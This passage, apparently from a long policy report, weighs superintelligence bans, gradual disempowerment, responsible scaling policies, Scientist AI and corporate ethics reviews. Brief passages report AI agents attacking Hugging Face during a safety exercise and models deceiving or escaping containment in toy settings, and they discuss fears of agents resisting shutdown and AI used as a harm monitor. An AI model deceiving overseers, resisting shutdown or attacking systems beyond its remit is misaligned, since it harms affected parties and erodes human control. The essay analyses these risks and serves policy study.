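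They mainly want to change the direction of AI development so that nobody builds superintelligence, but the limits they favour would also nearly halt the growth of capabilities. MIRI's *Summary* of a draft treaty gives these limits in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation. The treaty would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. Such a rule is easier to check than a rule against "dangerous" models, because inspectors can count chips. It would also stop large models that nobody intended for a dangerous purpose.

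In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which was behind the 2023 letter, published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The demand concerns the direction of development and leaves companies free to improve narrower tools as fast as they like. The accompanying press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), recommends such tools for health, energy and education. Requiring public support goes beyond the argument from risk, because it would forbid even a demonstrably safe superintelligence if the public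 did not want it.

In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, presented a bill that combined all three kinds of limit. It would ban superintelligence permanently (direction) and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules (pace). Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, which would give the department some control over scope. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, and that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

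The effect of a ban would depend on how it defined superintelligence. The signatories of the 2025 statement meant systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A strict regulator might apply that to products already on sale. The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the ability to deceive people or to help design biological weapons. Frontier developers already test their models for the ability to help design such weapons, so the department's choice of threshold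 could decide whether the ban affected present systems or only future ones. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares many of Sanders's fears, praised him for raising the issue but wanted "a more measured approach".

### Losing influence without a malfunction

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future through many small, individually reasonable decisions to use AI, even if no system rebelled or broke down. A ban on superintelligence might not prevent this, because it would address only the danger from a recognisable kind of machine.

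Kulveit and his co-authors start by asking why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of their answer is that people deliberately control these institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The rest is that the institutions cannot function without human work. A government that ruins its citizens loses tax revenue, and one that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd depends on the soldiers to obey. If AI did most work better and more cheaply, this dependence would fade. Deliberate control would weaken too, since a strike by people whose work nobody needs has no force. They compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens because they hardly tax them.

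Competition would drive the change. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that did not, and a country that relied on human officials and soldiers would fear falling behind its rivals. Using one institution to correct another might also backfire. For instance, a government could make up for lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for money while the state no longer needed their taxes or labor.

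A hypothetical case shows why testing would miss this. Over ten years, a government replaces its tax inspectors, benefits clerks and police analysts with AI systems. Testers find that each system makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, treats every group equally and follows its instructions. Every approval is justified on the evidence. By the end, though, a minister who gives an unlawful order no longer needs thousands of officials, who might refuse, to carry it out. That check came from the workforce as a whole, so no test of a single system could have detected its loss. Kulveit and colleagues write that the drift can occur while each system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

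Kulveit and his co-authors therefore want researchers to measure whole societies, for example by tracking AI's share of national income or the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These measures would guide limits on how much of the economy and the state people hand over to AI. A pause in training would not be enough, because companies could keep replacing people with the models they already had. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

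*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives and does not measure people's loss of power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests an earlier stage of this loss that researchers could observe. Before people compete with autonomous agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win business with work that departs from what their human members value, human values will already have lost some influence over the economy.

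Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios leave out politics. A philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, he says that Kulveit and his co-authors consider feedback that makes the problem worse but neglect feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, conflict and changes in public attitudes. Some opposition has already appeared, with Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, both opposing new data centres though they agree on little else. Kulveit and his colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence both governments and public opinion. Jedlička seems right that they describe a smoother loss of human leverage than history would suggest. But resistance depends on that leverage, so early protests are weak evidence that later ones would succeed.

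### Whether the risk is too speculative

Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so researchers cannot estimate the probability of catastrophe from past failures. The 2% used above is invented, and published estimates rest on judgement. A sceptic can reasonably ask why governments should halt a useful technology on such evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the theory and evidence point to near-certain disaster. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025) puts their estimate of the probability at around 95 to 99%, though it notes that they avoid giving a number. Few people could reach that figure without accepting several contested claims about how trained systems will behave once they are far more capable than any studied so far.

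*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a more modest argument, that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that a race to superintelligence would turn out well. That leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin, which most people would consider intolerable in any other industry. The philosopher William MacAskill answered that he had not disputed that claim, and that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not argue for a 10% risk. The difference matters for policy because, at 10%, supporters of a ban still have to show that it would lower the risk more than other measures would, and count the cures and other benefits it would delay.

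The modest version is easier to defend but a weaker basis for a treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that if AI had a 95% chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, some country might be reckless enough to take the gamble. They expect countries to comply with a treaty because they think leaders will come to see building superintelligence as suicide. Leaders who accepted only the modest version would have more reason to cheat.

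### What the extra time would be for

Another objection is that a pause would have achieved nothing because nobody could say how to use the time. Amodei recalls this as the usual question about slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks researchers can learn much about this from current models.

The objection was a little unfair to the signatories of the 2023 letter. They wanted laboratories and independent experts to agree on externally audited safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wanted new regulators, a way to track large concentrations of computing power, and liability for harm. Lawmakers could begin on all of this without stronger models. Six months was unrealistically short for the work, however. California's law requiring large developers to follow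 a published safety framework took effect almost three years after the letter.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a much longer period, saying that eighty years "might well be enough". On the book's website, they accept that monitoring cannot last forever and that the world would eventually need another solution. They suggest that one could be to make people more intelligent, so that they can work out how to control superintelligence. That would give the time a purpose, but it would also make their plan depend on a second speculative technology.

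Sanders's ban on superintelligence would be permanent, but his pause on advanced AI and the prohibition in the 2025 statement would each end when a condition is met. This ties the length of the delay to its purpose, but it gives great power to whoever decides whether the condition has been met. Scientists might never reach a consensus on superintelligence, which would make the statement's prohibition permanent. A new department could end Sanders's pause within months by issuing weak rules.

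### Common ground with critics of present injustice

The two groups of critics quarrel, but both reject the idea that the industry's present course is inevitable, and both object to letting a few companies decide it. The 2023 signatories asked about propaganda and lost jobs as well as the loss of control, and they cited work by Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, prominent critics of the harm that language models already do. A researcher who left Google in 2020 to study responsible AI supported slowing down in The Conversation's *I used to work at Google and now I'm an AI researcher* (2023). Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists who criticized the industry's direction in *How AI Fails Us*, signed the 2025 statement.

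Critics of AI disagree about which dangers deserve attention. Axios reports the view that talk of doom is "another form of hype for the AI industry" because it makes the products sound more powerful than they are, and that society should concentrate on effects at a human scale. The incidents of 2026 have weakened the claim that AI's power is exaggerated. The case for concentrating on human-scale effects is stronger, since a ban on superintelligence would still allow the sale of a tool that scores job applicants' faces.

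Some of those who fear catastrophe are just as dismissive of modest reforms, though of different ones. Astral Codex Ten compares MIRI's view of gradual safety work to its view of wearing a hard hat against an asteroid. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that any result short of an effective treaty would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", as quoted in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* (2025). The article adds that he considers model evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) meaningless without a total ban. His criticism therefore applies mainly to frontier safety frameworks and hardly at all to work against discrimination.

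Sanders's proposals offer a small test of whether one concern displaces the other. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that law would have to protect working families, privacy and civil rights as well as "the future of humanity". The summary of his September bill mentions neither workers nor civil rights, as someone worried about distraction would predict. But in June he had introduced a bill for a public wealth fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. He seems to have kept his earlier concerns but addressed them in separate bills.

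## The argument that reducing harm works and can itself change the course

Both groups of critics say that harm reduction leaves the course of AI development unchanged. Some defenders agree but say the work is still worth doing because it spares people harm. Others argue that safety work can change the course by delaying dangerous systems, persuading governments and rivals to act, and making other kinds of AI possible. This second claim is much more ambitious and needs different evidence.

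### Safer systems on the present course

In 2019 the health researcher Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It estimated how ill people were from how much their treatment had cost. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm rated the Black patients as healthier. In *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024) cite simulations in which correcting the disparity nearly triples the number of Black patients who get attention for chronic illness.

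Powles and Nissenbaum's objection to fixing face recognition has little force here, because whether reducing bias helps people depends on what the system does to those it picks out. People may be glad when a biased camera misses them, but a patient whom the health algorithm misses doesn't see a doctor.

Watson and his co-authors place their view between "sociotechnical dogmatism", the belief that technology will solve social problems and that most restrictions are harmful, and "sociotechnical skepticism", which emphasises the damage AI does. They accept much of the sceptics' evidence but object that sceptics often blame AI for faults found in most large organisations, and leave themselves no way to compare imperfect options. Refusing AI would also mean losing its benefits. Machine learning helped speed up the development of COVID-19 vaccines and helps engineers redesign dangerous roads. Watson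 and his co-authors instead propose "sociotechnical pragmatism", which means judging each system in its setting and letting the people affected decide which errors they will tolerate.

Watson and colleagues say that self-regulation has proved ineffective so far, and the case for reducing harm is not a case for leaving safety to companies. Their method also leaves room for refusal. The simulations compare a biased algorithm with a corrected one, but a hospital that has yet to buy any algorithm should also consider a simpler rule, such as offering extra care to everyone with three chronic illnesses. Patients at a hospital that already uses the biased algorithm would still benefit from the correction, whatever anyone decides later.

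### Strengthening society instead of restricting developers

A similar argument applies to catastrophic risk. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that governments should deal with such risks mainly through resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents. They think that drastic measures based on fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse. They also expect to have time. In slides with the same title, Narayanan writes that AI will transform society "over decades."

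They mainly argue against nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI in few hands. A 2026 sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls nonproliferation "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". Suppose a government tries to stop amateurs from making biological weapons by restricting access to capable models, and the restriction fails 10% of the time. It could instead have DNA suppliers screen their orders, hospitals watch for unusual infections, and health agencies stockpile treatments. If each of these defences failed 30% of the time, independently of the others, all three would fail only 2.7% of the time.

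The calculation assumes that the three defences fail independently, but an AI system good enough to coach an amateur past the DNA screening might also help with the other two. A government could also combine the three defences with the restriction on models, which would cut the failure rate to 0.27%. The sequel's other objections to extraordinary measures, which Downes quotes on his blog, are about fairness and procedure: such measures restrict people because of harms that have not happened, burden some who would not be directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government.

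Events have cast doubt on the timetable. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, because it was helping to build its own successors. This does not quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who have argued elsewhere that the bottleneck is often how fast people develop and adopt products. Hospitals may take years to reorganise around a model that can already prove a famous theorem. But slow adoption gave no protection when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because the attack happened during OpenAI's own safety exercise. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds the logical point that a technology can have gradual effects and still be unlike any before it.

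Resilience also has to be built before it can protect anyone, and the sequel concedes that governments have been reluctant to pay for it. A legal review in Jotwell points out that the case against drastic measures does not extend to laws on harms AI is already causing, such as deepfakes. Someone could agree with everything in *AI as Normal Technology* and still want to ban the use of AI to score job applicants' faces.

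### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

If a system will exist whatever any one developer does, making it safer is pure gain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls wondering whether to work in AI. He concluded that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI, so the question was "how" to build it as well as "whether" to. He thinks the "how" matters enormously when a sizeable number of organisations can build powerful AI. If the careful ones abstained, the others would carry on.

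The invented video hiring tool shows how much this argument depends on the chance that a careless rival will enter the market. Suppose a careful company's version would wrongly reject 400 able applicants a year, and the rival's version 1,000. If the rival is certain to enter and the careful company would win all its customers, entering prevents 600 wrongful rejections a year. But if the rival has only a 30% chance of entering, staying out leads to 300 wrongful rejections a year on average, fewer than the 400 the careful version would cause. Entering reduces harm on average only if the rival's chance of entering is above 40%.

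The careful company's entry may itself change the chance that the rival enters. Suppose the rival sees from the careful company's sales that there is a market, enters too, and takes half the customers. Together, the two versions would then wrongly reject 700 people a year. Staying out would have been better unless the rival had more than a 70% chance of entering anyway.

Critics reply that this argument can be used to excuse too much. If every company predicts that another will build a product anyway, they may all build it, even though each would rather nobody did, and so make their own prediction true. The first company to build the most effective version of a dubious system also makes it harder for the others to abstain.

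A separate reply concerns integrity. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but could get a job researching them. If George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the post. Judging by consequences alone, George should accept, but Williams thought this ignored the fact that George himself would be doing what he most opposes. An engineer may refuse to build a surveillance tool for the same reason. This explains why refusing can be honourable, but refusing does not help the people whom the zealous replacement goes on to harm.

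The reply about competition is the stronger of the two because it disputes the prediction that someone else will build the product. It also suggests that everyone could refuse together, as the American Institute of Architects requires its members to refuse to design execution chambers. AI engineers have no body that could impose such a rule. Until they do, "someone else will build it" is a good argument for improving products that many firms already sell, but a poor one for being the first to sell something.

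### Making safeguards a condition of progress

If-then commitments are the most direct way safety work might change the pace of development. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) first proposed the policies that became known as frontier safety frameworks. METR wanted each policy to cover capability limits, protections, tests, the response if a model passes a limit, including readiness to pause, and ways for outsiders to check that the company follows its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company's safety procedures fell behind.

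The conditional form appeals to people who disagree about the future. Someone who expects dangerous models next year expects the safeguards then too, while a sceptic who thinks such models will never arrive expects the company to run some tests and carry on.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, explained it in detail in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The ideal but unsafe test would be to give novices the model and see whether they succeeded. Researchers can instead set novices similar laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests, such as biology exams, are therefore much easier than the real task. A model that does badly on an exam probably couldn't guide a novice through making a weapon, but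 a good score doesn't show that it could.

A hypothetical hacking case shows the whole sequence. A developer plans to launch a model on 1 July. It considers a model dangerous if 10% of beginners could use it to break into a hospital's computer network, but it will act at 5% to leave a margin. If the model reaches 5%, the developer can't release it until testers are unable to get harmful help from it, and can't train anything more capable until the model's weights are safe from criminal gangs.

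| Month | Result | What the commitment requires |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early version answers 35 of 100 exam questions on hacking | Nothing yet, since so weak a model could hardly coach a beginner |
| April | The finished model answers 78 | A full trial on a simulated hospital network, because the exam can no longer rule out danger |
| June | With the model, 14 of 200 beginners break in; without it, 2 of 200 do | Both safeguards, because 7% is above 5% |
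| July | Hired burglars fail to steal the weights, but testers get harmful help in 6 of 40 attempts | No release, though training of the next model may continue |
| September | Engineers add a filter, and all 40 attempts fail | Release, about ten weeks late |

The commitment has delayed development by ten weeks, and it would also have stopped the next training run if the burglars had succeeded. It has not changed the kind of system the company builds, and a rival without such a rule could have spent the summer selling to the company's customers.

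The June result is also uncertain because each group had only 200 beginners. A measured success rate of 7% is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 11%, so the model might be below the company's margin or above the danger threshold. An executive who wants to launch will prefer the lower figure, so the policy has to specify in advance who decides and how they treat the uncertainty.

An if-then commitment also depends on where the company sets the threshold, and people may raise it as capabilities approach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes rules a cautious person might have written in 2020: halt development if AI behaves deceptively, breaks out of containment in a toy example, or shows some ability to act as an agent. Models have since done such things without a general halt. No company had adopted those rules, so none broke a promise, but the exercise suggests that people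 find danger signs less alarming once they are used to them.

### "Pauses done right" or "risk management done wrong"

In October 2023, weeks after the first responsible scaling policy (RSP) appeared, two essays reached opposite conclusions about the idea. Evan Hubinger defended it in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He worked at Anthropic, had helped draft its policy, and had earlier spent three years at MIRI. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign for companies to write that condition into their policies. Someone who wanted a permanent stop could ask for conditions that were practically impossible to meet.

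Hubinger thought companies would accept limits on future models more readily than on products already earning money. He argued that researchers could already test fairly reliably whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, but not whether it would try. Policies should therefore allow models that tests showed were too weak to be dangerous, and state explicitly that tests of whether a model would try were still missing. A developer whose model might be able to seize power would have to stop until researchers understood such models well enough to develop those tests. Meanwhile, governments would turn the voluntary policies into law, which he thought would be easy once all but a reckless minority of companies had signed up.

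In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Siméon Campos (2023, posting as simeon_c) compared the policies with practice in other dangerous industries. A nuclear operator starts with an acceptable level of risk. American rules, for example, require designs with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year. The operator then lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely each failure is, and makes changes until the total risk is low enough. AI companies had started with a list of worrying capabilities, without first setting an acceptable level of risk. Anthropic called one danger "unlikely" in its policy without saying whether that meant 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, so nobody could tell whether the safeguards were adequate. Campos wanted an independent panel to estimate the yearly chance of theft, misuse and accident, and to publish its figures.

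Campos objected most strongly to an escape clause. METR had suggested that a company might continue without adequate safeguards if less careful rivals were racing ahead and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Campos called this the "white knight clause" and said it killed the commitment, since no company regards itself as the villain. The clause writes the "someone else will build it" argument into the commitment and has the same flaw, because any company can invoke it.

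In a comment on the essay, Hubinger agreed that existing policies were insufficient. He thought the main disagreement was whether weak rules make stronger ones easier or harder to pass later. Campos thought there would be too little time to improve bad rules before AI became very dangerous. Hubinger expected AI's growing economic importance to create repeated opportunities for legislation.

Each has turned out partly right. California, New York and the EU now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and the voluntary policies helped shape those laws, as Hubinger had hoped. But the laws mostly require developers to have a policy, and they do not make a pause compulsory. A reader who reviewed Hubinger's essay in early 2025 thought its title was wrong about voluntary policies but might be roughly right about policies enforced by international regulation.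 Few of the idea's founders would object. Paul Christiano, who did much of the thinking behind it, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that voluntary policies raise the chance of a pause but do not replace regulation.

### Karnofsky's later account

Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and in 2026 led a rewrite of its policy that removed the implied promise to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. The three core goals he lists are to make companies hurry to build safeguards, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to create agreement about the risks.

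Karnofsky thinks the first had some success. To stop people from tricking Anthropic's models into helping with chemical and biological weapons, researchers had to build filters, engineers had to install them in every product, and managers had to refuse some customers who wanted exemptions. These people worked in different departments and had other priorities. A public commitment gave them a common goal, and he believes the models would not have become so resistant without something like it.

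More demanding goals had the opposite effect. The old policy implied that future models would need protection against theft by foreign governments. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not achieve this in time without slowing down, perhaps for years. Staff knew that declaring a model dangerous enough to need this protection could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were not that dangerous, though he does not think the company made unreasonable judgements. He now believes a good target is ambitious but achievable.

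Readers' comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* dispute Karnofsky's account of the history. One reader recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to, but makes an exception for Karnofsky, whose own remarks seemed consistent over time. Another disagrees, citing his paper for the Carnegie Endowment. In that paper, Karnofsky does include delaying development "if needed" in his definition of an if-then commitment, but he also discusses escape clauses and warns that voluntary promises won't stop companies from racing towards large profits. He was more consistent than the second reader suggests, but the public could easily have taken the promise to be firmer than he did.

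Karnofsky's account supports a narrower claim than Hubinger's. If-then commitments can make a company build protections it would otherwise have neglected, and may delay a release while it builds them. Karnofsky does not believe that these commitments will lead any frontier developer to slow down significantly on its own. If he is right, they mainly affect the quality of safeguards until a government enforces them.

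### Evidence that persuades others

Karnofsky's third goal was a way to change the course without relying on one company's restraint. When a model reached a threshold, the developer would publish the evidence, and governments and rivals would see that they too had to act.

Anthropic (2026) concedes that this mostly did not happen. Once its models could pass most of the quick and easy tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before the trial finished. Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

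A cautious company acts when it can't show that a model is safe, whereas a government usually wants proof of danger before it restricts an industry. Capability tests can go a long time without showing that a model is either safe or dangerous. During that time, a developer may add safeguards in response to the results even if nobody else acts on them.

Accidents seem to have been more persuasive. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) said that governments should pass limited rules while they waited to see if there was evidence for stronger ones. By September Amodei, the chief executive of a frontier developer, wanted the whole industry to slow down, because of AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. The attack was an unplanned failure that came from a safety exercise, so safety work did produce evidence that helped change his mind.

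### A race to the top

Companies may also copy one another's good practices, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". In his account, one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity then pushes its rivals to adopt it. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

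There is some evidence that other companies follow Anthropic's lead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some companies have built similar filters against help with biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI policy research centre, counts eleven other companies that have adopted such frameworks since Anthropic published the first. But some of the eleven might have published one even if Anthropic had not, because METR was consulting several parties about these policies before the first one appeared, Karnofsky was urging companies to adopt them, and governments obtained promises at the Seoul summit.

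Rivals can also copy a company that weakens its commitments. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken theirs. Companies are probably less likely to copy a safety measure if it is expensive. A filter for a narrow set of questions costs little and impresses recruits, while a six-month delay could lose customers to every rival that does not delay too. The race to the top is therefore more likely to spread safeguards than to slow development.

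Amodei admits another difficulty, which is that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". To set the best example, Anthropic has to build some of the most capable models, which gives its competitors a reason to hurry. He replies that a company can still have some influence when it is behind, that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record on the whole justifies the strategy.

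These sacrifices show that Anthropic does not always put speed first, but not that the field is safer than it would have been without the company, which is the strategy's aim. Suppose competition from Anthropic means dangerous models will arrive in three years instead of four. Anthropic's example would then have to help the industry do four years of safety work in three just to make up for the lost year. Amodei has an obvious stake in whether the strategy has worked, and neither he nor his critics can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

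### Research that makes another kind of AI possible

Filters and thresholds make the present kind of AI safer. Research can also change the direction of AI development by giving developers something else to build. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a general principle now usually called differential technology development. He argued that even if people will eventually invent every possible technology, they can influence the order, and should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. For example, they should try to develop a vaccine before anyone engineers the virus it protects against.

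The principle covers several kinds of work. Some research makes a dangerous technology safer to use, for example by improving a chatbot's filters. Some creates a separate defence, such as software that finds and repairs security flaws before attackers exploit them. Some develops a substitute, such as solar power for coal. Only a substitute removes the need for the original technology, but it is the hardest to develop because it has to be good enough for people to switch.

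The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a substitute of this kind, called Scientist AI, in 2025. Most leading companies are building agents, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. Bengio fears that a very capable agent could deceive people or resist being switched off, because doing so would help it reach its goal. Scientist AI would have no goals and take no actions. One part would form theories to explain the available data and estimate how probable each theory is. Another would use the theories to answer questions and state how uncertain each answer is.

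Such a system could help researchers design experiments. It could also guard an agent that someone else built. Suppose a company's agent proposes to delete a set of files, and the company blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm. Scientist AI considers why the files might exist and estimates the chance of harm at 3%, so the company's software blocks the deletion. Scientist AI gains nothing from the agent's success, so it should have no motive to let a harmful action through.

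The proposal has technical and commercial difficulties. A program that repeatedly asked Scientist AI which action would be most likely to achieve some aim, and carried out each answer, would combine with it to form an agent. Training might also give the system hidden goals, even though its designers wanted it to have none. And many customers want an AI that books flights or writes programs, which a system that only answers questions can't do by itself. If companies use Scientist AI mainly as a guard on agents, it could make them safe enough to sell more widely, and so reinforce the course of development it was supposed to replace.

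A less ambitious change would be to start from a field's needs. Hartman, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, criticise technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. Researchers who hold it tend to treat the people affected as future customers. Hartman and colleagues want teams to include those people from the start, choose measures of success that suit the field, and test their systems in stages before wide use. A team working this way with farmers might conclude that poor harvest data is a bigger problem than the lack of a better model. But a project on crop yields competes with general-purpose agents only for money and staff, and does not stop anyone from building them.

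Research of this kind gives developers an alternative but no reason to choose it. An if-then rule could supply one. Under Hubinger's plan, a developer that could not explain what was happening inside a potentially dangerous model would have to stop enlarging it and move resources into finding out. If a government enforced that rule, and systems without goals proved easier to understand, their developers could keep enlarging them while developers of agents had to wait.

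## How often ethics reviews have stopped or changed a product

Companies rarely announce that they decided not to build an AI system, so nobody can calculate how often an ethics review stops one. Some reviews have led companies to turn down profitable work. But the evidence suggests that AI systems are more often cancelled because they do not work, cost too much or cause a scandal than because of an ethics review.

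### Why organisations abandon AI systems

The most systematic evidence comes from Chappidi and Singh, who looked for abandoned systems in two places. One was the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced database of incidents involving AI, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched its descriptions of organisations' responses for words such as "withdrawal", "suspension" and "scrapped", and found 143 matches. They discarded 52 because the incident did not involve an AI system, or the organisation had only updated its system or later brought it back. That left 91 abandoned systems, about 4% of the database.

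They also surveyed people who commission, build or oversee AI. The 28 eligible respondents described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five more that they thought their organisations should have abandoned.

| Reason that contributed to the decision | Incident database (91 systems) | Survey (12 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or pressure from users, staff, experts or the public | 45–48 | 6 |
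| Law and regulation | 37–38 | 1 |
| Trouble during development, such as bad data or poor performance | 23–26 | 11 |
| Organisational priorities and politics | 3–10 | 8 |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 | 6 |

Most systems had more than one reason. The ranges appear because the paper's text and its summary table give different counts.

Ethical concerns contributed to 89% of the cases in the database but only a quarter of those in the survey. The three survey cases that involved ethical concerns also had other problems. For example, one team abandoned a system for identifying high-risk labour operations partly because it had no reliable record of which fishing vessels had broken the rules.

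The two sources differ so much because they record systems abandoned at different stages. People add an incident to the database when a system has caused trouble, and 77 of the 91 systems were already in use when their owners gave them up. At least nine of the 12 in the survey ended earlier, while the team was still defining the problem, collecting data or evaluating the model. Twelve cases from volunteers can't represent the industry, but they suggest that unreleased systems are abandoned more often because of ordinary technical failures than because of ethical objections.

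Few of the survey respondents' organisations had a formal way to decide whether a system should go ahead at all, which is partly why ethics reviews seldom stopped anything. Some teams also discovered basic problems late. Two trained a model before giving up on their projects because they had no trustworthy labels for it to learn from.

Chappidi and Singh suggest that critics make more use of reasons other than ethics. A manager unmoved by a privacy warning may respond to an estimate of what a lawsuit would cost. Stanford University cited running costs when it took down Alpaca, a language model that critics had faulted for spreading misinformation. But such reasons can disappear, whereas an objection to a system's purpose would still apply. Respondents said their organisations might return to abandoned projects when they had "more time" or "better employee bandwidth".

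Companies sometimes change a system instead of abandoning it. HireVue, which sells video-interview software, removed facial analysis from its screening algorithm but continued to offer the algorithm. Chappidi and Singh excluded this case because the company had not abandoned the product. But the change matters a good deal to an applicant with facial paralysis. It also narrows the system's scope by removing one basis on which employers could judge people. Counting only abandoned systems therefore understates what pressure on companies achieves.

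### Refusals at Google, Microsoft and IBM

A few ethics reviews have refused work that a company wanted. The best-known cases come from a Reuters investigation, which Euronews republished in full as *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). In September 2020, a financial firm asked Google's cloud business for an AI system to help decide whom to lend money to. Google expected such systems to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. An ethics committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers unanimously rejected the project because a model trained on past lending would probably repeat past discrimination. The committee also ruled out all other deals involving creditworthiness until Google could solve this problem.

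The committee objected to bias rather than to automated lending itself, and it told the sales team that Google still aimed to develop credit products someday. Its refusal would last only until research on fairness improved. This fits Powles and Nissenbaum's argument that trying to fix bias distracts from asking whether a system should be built at all. Loan applicants were still better off than if Google had sold the system and promised to fix it later.

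Early in the pandemic, IBM's board went further and turned down a client's request for face recognition that could detect fevers and face coverings, because staff could make the same checks by hand with less intrusion on privacy. The decision concerned the direction of development as well as harm, since the board compared the AI system with doing without one.

A Microsoft panel spent more than two years debating software that could imitate a person's voice from a short sample. The software could help people who had lost their speech, but it could also produce political deepfakes. The review delayed the product and changed its scope, but Microsoft released it in February 2021 on condition that customers prove the speaker's consent and that trained staff approve each sale.

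Google's company-wide panel also held back new services for reading emotions, partly because facial expressions mean different things in different cultures. Google was already selling a service from 2015 that sorted faces into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise, and it only placed that one under review. Reviewers seem to find it easier to block a new product than to withdraw one that customers already use.

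### What the record leaves out

These accounts came from the executives who run the reviews, and they had good reason to describe the times their committees stopped or changed a product. Rights activists told Reuters that such committees cannot be truly independent and that competition limits how much they disclose.

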